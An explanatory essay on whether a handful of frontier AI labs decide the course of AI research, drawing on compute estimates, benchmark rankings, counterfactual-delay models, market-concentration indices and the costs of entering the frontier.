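# Whether a few frontier labs decide the course of AI research

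## What a frontier lab is and what it means for one to change the course of AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Current ones write software, answer expert questions in most fields and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models itself, rather than building products on someone else's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Only "a handful of companies and research labs" build the most powerful systems, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases on the industry.

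Because there are so few frontier labs, one could argue that AI would have advanced more slowly, more openly or with different safeguards if one company had decided differently. Sceptics answer that progress depends on faster chips, published research and commercial demand, and that if one lab had held back, another would have done much the same thing a few months later. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so testing either claim requires knowing which decisions a lab makes and what those decisions could change.

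### How a lab makes a frontier model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Few developers disclose how they carry out each stage. An exception is a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which described six models in the technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) and also released its data, code and training logs. The models are somewhat behind the frontier, but the team built them in the same sequence of stages.

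Pre-training takes most of the computing power. The developer gathers and filters an enormous body of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm uses the errors to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A leading developer's run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Developers want to avoid repeating a run of that size, so they use small experiments to help settle the main choices beforehand. The K2-Horizon team, for instance, picked its mix of web pages, code and mathematics by forecasting how candidate mixes would score at full scale.

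The lab also has to decide when to stop a training run, and test scores can mislead it. *No Second Run* (2026) describes runs in which the unfinished model's test scores stalled while the performance it could reach with further training kept improving. A lab that trusted those scores could end the run too early or change a recipe that was working.

Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. The developer shows it worked examples and rewards it for good results, such as code that passes its tests. The K2-Horizon team used rewards to train five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, science and following instructions. It then merged their weights into a single model and trained that model on more worked examples. The whole process took about thirteen days. During post-training, the lab decides which skills to develop and which behaviour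 to encourage or penalise. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing power when the model is used.

Testing goes on throughout, and the lab has a lot of latitude in choosing what to look for, how often to look and what result would make it hold a model back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews developers' plans for managing severe risks. It gave one developer zero for evaluation frequency because the developer had not committed to any interval, either in months or in added computing power.

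The lab then decides whether and how to release a new model. It may use the model only internally, including for its own research. It may also sell access over the internet while keeping the weights private, or publish the weights (an "open-weight" release) so that anyone can run and modify the model.

All of these choices depend on how a lab allocates its chips. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a lab as splitting one stock of computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, so that more for one use leaves less for the others.

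### What there is to change

The course of AI has four parts: how fast the field progresses, which directions researchers pursue, how openly they share results, and which safety practices are in use. A lab can affect one of these and have little effect on another.

Anthropic is a useful example because its chief executive has said publicly which changes the company can make alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a three-step plan for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic committed by itself to the step on safety practice, which gives outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. Limiting the rate of progress requires the other companies and government support, and a third step requires other countries. By Amodei's account, then, one lab can change how it tests its models but cannot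 set the pace of the field.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made the larger claim that Anthropic lowers the risk from the whole industry compared with a world in which the company did not exist. Amodei attributes this partly to recruitment. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is testimony from an interested party, without figures, but it is the right kind of claim because it concerns what rivals did that they would not have done otherwise. Amodei also concedes that while a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic could therefore be improving safety practice while worsening the speed problem it wants to solve.

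### "If we do not, someone else will"

The counterfactual impact of a lab's decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the lab had decided otherwise. It can be much smaller than the visible achievement. The standard illustration, from 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned down the job, someone else would probably have taken it and saved most of the same patients, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is well below a hundred lives.

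AI companies face the same argument, that if they slow down, a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

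80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, wrote *Replaceability arguments are overblown* to take back part of the replaceability argument, which it had promoted. It argues that often no suitable substitute exists and the job stays empty, and that some firms have no fixed number of posts. For example, the trading firm Jane Street hires every qualified person it can find, so one more employee displaces nobody.

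This objection applies fairly well to labs. A hospital has a set number of surgical posts, but there is no set number of frontier labs, so if Anthropic closed, no vacancy would open for a successor. Some customers and investors would look for alternatives, but the existing rivals would already be working at their own speed, so they would replace Anthropic only partly and over time. The argument also assumes that rivals carry on regardless, which need not be true. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, if the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits is high enough, it is irrational for both to keep racing, and the leader sometimes pauses out of self-interest.

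The argument can also be misused morally, and 80,000 Hours lists "ignoring direct harm" among the ways people misapply it. A dangerous product is not harmless just because a rival would have shipped the same one.

Anyone who claims that a lab changed the course of AI has to name a decision, establish what rivals were doing at the time, and show either that they would not soon have done the same or that the effect lasted after they caught up. Since almost anything would be done by someone else eventually, a person arguing that the lab was replaceable has to name a particular rival with the chips, the people and the intention to do the same thing, and say when it would have done so. That rival must not have depended on the lab it is supposed to replace. If the claim covers more than the speed of progress, the rival must also have published as much and taken similar care over safety.

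### Three labs and one result

Suppose lab A is about to reach some result that lab B would reach in four months and lab C in nine, all working independently. Without A, the result would arrive four months later, so A's counterfactual impact on the date is four months, however brilliant its work. Removing only B or only C would cause no delay, because A would still arrive first. But without both A and B, the delay would be nine months, which is more than the sum of their individual effects. So the leading labs can together determine the pace of AI even if no single one of them does.

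The four-month figure assumes that B was not borrowing from A. But followers read the leader's papers, imitate its products, hire its staff and train their own models on its outputs (distillation). Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what happens to such a follower when the leader stops. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while borrowing closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. As the gap shrinks, there is less to borrow, and the follower slows down.

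Suppose B is 100 units of capability behind A and advances 25 units a month, so it lags by four months. Of those 25 units, 5 come from B's own research and 20 are borrowed from A. If A stops, B has less left to borrow as it catches up. With 50 units to go, it borrows only 10 units a month and advances 15. Near the end, it advances little more than the 5 units from its own research. B therefore needs about eight months to catch up, rather than four.

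In general, if *s* is the share of B's progress that came from A at the moment A stopped, Gan's formula comes to

delay ÷ original lag = −ln(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

The delay is 1.5 times the lag at a share of 58%, twice the lag at 80%, and three times the lag at 94%. For B, whose lag is four months, that means a delay of six, eight or twelve months. If the delay is twelve months, C gets there first, at month nine, provided that C doesn't rely on A either.

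These multiples are only as reliable as the assumed share. Gan built the model for two rival countries and inferred, rather than measured, a share of about 80% from a scenario with a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a frontier company may be able to keep some of its advances from spreading, through secret algorithms or proprietary data. The more A succeeds in this, the less B was following A, and the closer the true delay is to the plain lag. The model also assumes that B can still learn from A's earlier findings after A stops. If A had never existed, B would have started further back.

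A second correction shortens the delay, because a closed lab's staff and chips go elsewhere. The chips are unlikely to go unused. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running years ahead, and the suppliers would want another customer. Suppose B had as many chips as A and takes over all of A's. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace, so doubling it makes B's own research about 1.4 times as fast. An independent B then arrives in 2.8 months instead of four. A B that drew 80% of its progress from A arrives in about 6.7 months instead of eight, a smaller gain because the chips speed up only the small part of the progress that was its own. These figures leave out the staff, who may well matter more than the chips. If the people who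 were about to finish the result at A finish it at B, the delay could be only weeks.

A lab that holds back but keeps its people and chips can delay a result longer than a lab that shuts down, because its rivals don't get those people and chips.

### Delay and lasting change

In every version of the example the result arrives, and from then on the world may look much as it would have anyway. A change is lasting if it remains after the rivals have caught up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses two terms for how this happens. Path dependence means that past decisions constrain present ones. Lock-in means that a choice becomes hard to reverse once established, often because of sunk costs and organisational routines more than technical merit.

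AI research looks prone to both. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) notes that so much time has gone into shared software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch that it is very hard to switch to methods the software does not suit. *Making Intelligence* (2022) draws on the researcher Sara Hooker, who found several cases in the history of computing where an idea won because it suited the available hardware and software, not because it was better.

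The boldest claim of this kind is about AlexNet, the neural network with which a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Its margin of victory set off the whole field's shift to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) argues that if someone had entered a suitable alternative method that year, it might have attracted the same wave of investment and improved in much the same way. Scores in such contests had already been rising for decades before deep learning. If so, a single entry set the direction of research for a decade or more but affected its speed much less.

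It is very uncertain whether the alternatives are any good. No one has put comparable money behind them, and *Should attention be all we need?* accepts that this is the only way to find out. Perhaps deep learning won because it benefits unusually strongly from more computing power. If so, another team would have discovered this before long, and AlexNet only made it happen sooner.

A mere delay can also have a lasting effect if people use the time, though four months in which nobody does anything different would achieve very little. Amodei argues that an extra year or two spent making models reliably do what their developers intend, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level by almost two thirds, although this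 figure is only illustrative.

### Why the number of labs does not settle it

Even if only a few labs do frontier AI research, any one of them may have little effect on its course. If there are three labs that work independently, use similar methods and reach each result a week apart, removing any one of them would delay each result by a week at most.

A lab can change the course of AI even when there are many labs. If there were fifty, for example, forty-nine might copy the fiftieth. AlexNet came from one small academic group in a large research community, and it changed the field. Having fewer labs does make such influence more likely, because the gaps between labs can be longer and each lab has a larger share of the chips and talent. But whether a few labs decide the course of research depends on how far labs lag behind each other, how much they copy and how differently they behave, none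 of which can be learned by counting labs.

The number of labs also affects different parts of AI's course differently. One lab can make a powerful model available to everybody by publishing its weights, even if forty-nine others keep theirs secret. But each company can slow only its own pace, as *Who Can Say No?* observes, so every additional lab at the frontier is one more that has to agree to a general slowdown.

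## How many frontier labs there are and how concentrated the field is

The number of companies that would have to agree to a slowdown depends on which ones count as frontier labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the highest-scoring models in November 2026. Those three, Meta and xAI are probably the five AI developers that use the most computing power. Counting every developer of language models brings the total to 47. The basis for the count matters because one lab among three can plausibly steer the field, while one among 47 mostly can't.

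### Who has the best models

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests new models, publishes a widely watched ranking that combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. The version it introduced on 27 October has nine tests covering four equally weighted areas: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Tests with private questions or withheld answers account for 60% of the score, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

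Three labs were close together at the top of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in November 2026. On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google and Anthropic also had older models at 60 and 59.

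On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places, and Google's best model scored 50. Google's best score then rose 11 points in 22 days.

The leading group was different again over the summer. In August, Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX and also known as SpaceXAI), was level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). On 2 September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came third overall, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). By November, a newer Meta model, Muse Wonder, scored only 44 on the new index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

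The new tests probably account for part of Meta's fall, and they certainly put open-weight models further behind the leader. The best of these trailed by 3 points on the old tests and by 12 on the new ones. The best on the new tests, with a score of 46, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, which had not yet released the weights. One of the widest gaps was on scientific research tasks, where Kimi scored 34% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%. That gap seems more relevant to who can advance research than the narrow gap on the old tests.

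DeepSeek and Z.ai, also Chinese, each had a model that scored 32, below Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. A cutoff of 50 points therefore gives three labs, while 40 adds Moonshot and Meta, and 30 adds DeepSeek and Z.ai. Counting every lab that came first on at least one of the nine tests gave five labs in October, including Moonshot, which led on a test of command-line work, Google, on office automation, and Meta, on another office-work test.

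All of these scores are less reliable than they look. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 with about $10 of computing per task and 35 with about $1, so a lab's rank depends partly on how much its customers are willing to pay. Outsiders can also rank only the models they have access to, so a lab that keeps its best model for its own researchers will look weaker than it is.

### Who has the most chips

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines frontier developers more broadly, including the labs with the most computing power and those with less that are still globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese labs. But Epoch AI has so far published estimates only for five American labs, because its researchers know the American industry better.

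The unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. These are the estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for December 2025:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
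| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Ranking the labs by number of chips doesn't give the same order as ranking them by test scores. Anthropic had about two thirds as many chips as OpenAI and made the top-ranked model eleven months later. Meta had nearly a million chips, but its Muse Wonder scored slightly below Moonshot's Kimi.

The figures are more reliable for some labs than for others. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also makes an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. The result is 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

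Anthropic's computing capacity is harder to estimate. The main evidence is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI isn't a neutral source, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have paid less because it added much of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. Epoch AI widens the interval around its estimate to allow for this uncertainty.

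It is hard to decide how much of Google's and Meta's computing to count, because neither company says exactly how much its frontier lab gets. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five labs together probably used under half. Epoch AI warns that these numbers are more tentative than its usual data.

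The range for OpenAI's share comes mostly from uncertainty about the world total. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100s, but customers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI's 1.7 million was 11% of the total. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share was 14%.

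Adding Anthropic and xAI brings the share to about 20% to 30%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips, and if each gives roughly half its chips to its frontier lab, that adds about 15 percentage points.

The September estimates in the table make "under half" look likely but not safe. The five medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million. (Adding medians is a rough method, but the problem would remain with a better one.)

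These shares also understate how much of frontier research the five labs do, because much of the world's other computing has little to do with frontier models. It is used for running recommendation systems, serving existing open-weight models, and work in robotics or biology.

The balance is shifting towards the largest labs. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. More recently, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole of one xAI data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. The rented capacity is about half of what xAI had at the end of 2025, although xAI is building more.

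Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Use is a better measure than ownership here, because a lab that rents chips decides which experiments to run on them, although the owner can raise the price or favour another customer.

### A much longer list

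The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding. The number of developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of available models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period.

The OECD counts the developers on the "AI Economic Frontier", those whose models offer the best performance available at some price. That number rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and models typically stay on the frontier for only a few months. Even so, the OECD describes the market as "highly oligopolistic".

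Both numbers are more useful to a customer than to someone asking who moves research forward. A developer can get onto the economic frontier with a mediocre model if the model is cheap enough. The long list still matters for research because any of the 47 might have the next idea that everyone copies, as with AlexNet, though most of them couldn't afford to try it at full scale.

### One number for concentration

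A plain count of labs treats the largest and the smallest as equals. Economists usually account for size with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market have an HHI of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, while a monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. In this example it is about 2.6.

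Published figures for AI differ by a factor of ten. Three come from Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a fourth from Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026).

| Shares of what | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in 2025, by developer (Akimitsu) | about 490 | 20 developers |
| Use on the OpenRouter platform, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 1,149 | 8.7 developers |
| The market for running language models, early 2026 (Du) | 2,086 | 4.8 firms |
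| Models released in 2026 up to July, by country (Akimitsu) | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

The lowest figure gives every model in the sample equal weight, whether it is a company's flagship or a minor variant. The sample also uses a broad definition of a frontier model, which 164 models met in 2025 alone. Chinese organisations released 79 of these and American ones 68, although Chinese models score well below the best American ones.

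OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about two thirds of its activity in July 2026, and no provider had as much as a fifth. As Akimitsu cautions, these figures cover one platform at one time, not the whole market.

Du finds that the market used to be far more concentrated. The HHI was 4,558 in early 2023, when OpenAI had 65% of the market. By early 2026, OpenAI's share had fallen to 34%, DeepSeek's had risen from zero to 13% in 18 months, and the four largest firms together held 81%. DeepSeek's 13% share is hard to reconcile with sales, because Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. An HHI based on revenue shares would probably be higher.

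Du calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated" based on the 2010 US merger guidelines, which set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500. As Akimitsu notes, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023. By the current standard, the market is highly concentrated and was at every date for which Du gives a figure. The model-count and OpenRouter figures are below 1,800.

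The country figure is the least reliable, because it comes from only 23 models. If one of them had come from the second-placed country instead of the first, the index would have been more than 300 points lower. In 2025, the last complete year, the Chinese and American shares of 48% and 41% imply an HHI of a little over 4,000, equivalent to about 2.5 countries with equal shares. Labs in one country share a government, which matters for regulation and export controls, but they don't decide together what to research, so the country figure doesn't measure how concentrated research decisions are.

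How concentrated the field appears can depend on how the market is defined. Treating the five labs in Epoch AI's table as the whole field gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 2,200, the same as a field of 4.5 equal-sized labs. If the market is instead all 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide, those five labs contribute only about 325 points to the index.

### Whether the labs' surprises cancel out

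The HHI has a second use, more relevant to whether single labs matter. Firms have good and bad years for reasons of their own, and in a large economy these might cancel out. If a million equal-sized firms had independent fortunes, the whole economy would swing only a thousandth as much as a typical firm.

In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011), the economist Xavier Gabaix showed that firms' individual ups and downs don't average out across an economy when a few firms are very large, because the small ones can't offset them. He estimated that the individual ups and downs of the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in US output growth.

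The same calculation works for labs. Suppose that each lab's progress in a year differs from expectations by some typical amount, perhaps because of a failed training run or a lucky idea. Suppose also that these surprises are independent and equally large, and that the field's progress is the average of the labs' progress, weighted by their shares. Then

field's typical surprise = one lab's typical surprise × √(HHI ÷ 10,000)

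The multiplier is 0.22 at an HHI of 490 and 0.46 at an HHI of 2,086. If a typical lab's results for the year are 20% better or worse than expected, the field's results are about 4% better or worse at the lower HHI and about 9% at the higher one.

One lab's decision affects the field's output in proportion to that lab's share. If a lab with 34% of the field cut its output by a fifth, the field's output would fall by about 7%, provided that nobody else reacted.

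But other labs do react, and when they copy one lab's good idea, they all have a good year, so their surprises aren't independent. If the correlation between any two labs' surprises is *r*, and *h* is HHI ÷ 10,000, the multiplier becomes √(*h* + *r*(1 − *h*)). With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.72 at an HHI of 490 and 0.78 at 2,086. Concentration then makes hardly any difference, since a field of twenty equal labs is almost as exposed to surprises as a field of five.

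However, a high correlation doesn't prove that any lab is influential. The labs all depend on the same few suppliers, whose markets are much more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins an AI chip to its memory, for which Akimitsu gives an HHI of 8,100. The index is at or near 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A fire at either company could slow every lab at once, even though no lab had chosen to slow down.

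Competition can also make the field move less than the formula predicts. If a lab does badly and its staff and customers move to a rival, the rival's gains partly offset the lab's losses.

### Which measure suits a question about research

Regulators look at market shares to judge whether a seller can raise prices. Shares of sales are a weaker guide to influence over research. They matter indirectly because revenue pays for chips and staff, but a lab that gives away a widely studied model may sell almost nothing.

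Computing power used for research is a better measure, because it limits how many experiments a lab can run and how large they can be. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve customers, according to Epoch AI. The research and training half comes to about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic had less computing power but used most of it for research and training, so it was probably closer to OpenAI in research than the totals in the table suggest.

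The chip estimates don't measure the quality of a lab's ideas, and a lab with a better method can get more out of fewer chips. They also leave out the Chinese labs, where better methods may matter most.

Research computing, like any average over labs, also can't show how far the second-best lab is behind the best. The ranking shows this gap better, but only on particular tests and for released models. In mid-November 2026, second and third place were about a point apart.

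A lab's total computing power is the best available stand-in for the direct effect of its decisions. OpenAI has about 28% of the combined computing power of the five best-resourced labs, Google DeepMind 26% and Anthropic 19%. A change of research plan at any one of them could therefore redirect about that share. A lab can have a larger effect on the field only by changing what its rivals do.

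## What it takes to become a frontier lab

If one of the leading labs stopped work, a new company could in principle take its place. The basic methods are public, and the K2-Horizon team also published its data and code. But a newcomer has to pay for far more than one training run, and most who try end up somewhat behind the leaders.

### What a frontier model costs

The final training run of a frontier model now costs between about $400 million and $1.5 billion. The lower figure is based on Epoch AI's database of models. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses that database to chart the most expensive run to date and finds that the cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. The chart may well miss the most expensive runs, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025. The higher figure is an assumption for 2026 in a scenario study by Matsuoka (2026), *Memory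 Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, which projects a cost of $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if the current shortage of memory chips lasts.

In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the cost of 45 frontier models from hardware wear and electricity use. They found that costs were growing 2.4-fold a year and put GPT-4 at about $40 million. Extending that trend to July 2026 gives about $740 million, well within the range of the two current estimates.

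Amodei was further off. In an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, he predicted that models would cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. That looks several times too high for a single training run, but it is fairly close to what a lab spends on all its research computing. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on that in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports.

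The gap between the two amounts is mostly experiments. Before the final run, a lab tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public:

| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
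|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar it spent on the final training runs of released models. The ratio may be higher now. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If research and training take about half of that, as they did in 2025, a $1.5 billion training run would be 6% of the research budget.

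### Chips and power

A data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spread over the life of the buildings and the chips, that comes to about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's estimate rises to $13 billion a year if the chips stay useful for only three years and falls to $7 billion if they stay useful for seven.

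xAI had the fewest chips of the five big American labs at the end of 2025, about 615,000 H100-equivalents. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to electricity, a newcomer would need about 0.7 gigawatts to match that, which would cost around $25 billion to build. And it would be matching last year's xAI. Anthropic's lenders are paying for one large batch of chips in about 16 stages spread over more than a year, and the leaders keep growing in the meantime.

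Late entrants also face higher costs. Matsuoka compares a company that buys new chips in 2026 with one that has already recovered the cost of its older chips. The newcomer pays peak prices for memory and has to recover that cost over four years, while the incumbent only has to cover electricity and operations. The newcomer's cost of serving a model is therefore 3.2 times as high. The ratio falls to 1.9 in 2027, then rises to three or more by the end of the decade as incumbents recover the cost of more of their chips.

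This comparison probably overstates a new lab's disadvantage. It is about serving customers, whereas training a frontier model takes many new chips, even for incumbents. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their chips, so much of the advantage belongs to the cloud companies.

A lab can rent computing capacity instead of owning it, but renting has become expensive. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. Capacity at short notice costs even more. Anthropic pays xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another. That much would cover the yearly cost of owning about 1.8 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's cost model. The data centre that Anthropic rents whole has about 0.3 gigawatts. Nobody outside the deal knows how much of the other one is included, but the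 premium over owning looks large.

Where a lab can get electricity matters as much as the price. Sites that already have a large grid connection and permits are scarce, and a newcomer can save time by leasing one from a developer. Anthropic is using five such sites, none larger than 430 megawatts. The country matters too. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts for AI would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Any of the three could still power one frontier lab.

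### Export controls

Chinese labs have an extra problem, because American export controls keep the most efficient chips out of Chinese data centres. Cheaper construction makes up for little of this. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that the buildings for a 400-megawatt data centre cost $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. The $1.6 billion saving is only about a tenth of the cost of an American data centre of that size, including chips, so a modest disadvantage in chips would cancel it.

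The alternative is to buy Chinese chips, if enough are available. In September 2026 DeepSeek was planning a large order from Huawei, but component shortages could delay delivery, according to a news briefing that ran alongside The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

The US government has also restricted access to models. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

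Such a rule takes American models away from foreign labs that study them or use them to write code. But it also gives foreign customers who have just been cut off without warning a good reason to pay for a local alternative, even a worse one.

### Capital

In November 2026, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned stock-market listing and disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Google's cloud business alone accounts for $121 billion of that total.

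The total is less alarming than it sounds, because the payments run until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could cover about two years of such payments even if it earned nothing. It needs growth to make the later payments, and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, reckons that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the computing.

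Anthropic reached the frontier on surprisingly little money. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A newcomer probably couldn't reach the frontier on a net $10 billion today. Anthropic started in 2021, when frontier training runs were far cheaper, and its revenue grew along with its costs.

A lab can also borrow using someone else's credit. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders came to provide nearly all of that money.

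Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy racks of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The company repays the investors from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, covers most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Part of the difference is because they are also last in line for repayment. Google gives similar support to the data centres that will house the chips.

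Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' growth. I would not extend that to newcomers.

 A newcomer needs a supplier that is willing to stand behind it, and Google, which did this for Anthropic, runs a rival lab.

### Staff, data and know-how

A frontier lab needs relatively few people, but they are expensive. In May 2026 Anthropic was earning about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other large technology company, so both can afford to pay a great deal to keep someone. When Meta set out to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and personally delivered soup to some of them. He also promised the new lab as much computing power as anyone in the industry had, which a newcomer without chips can't do.

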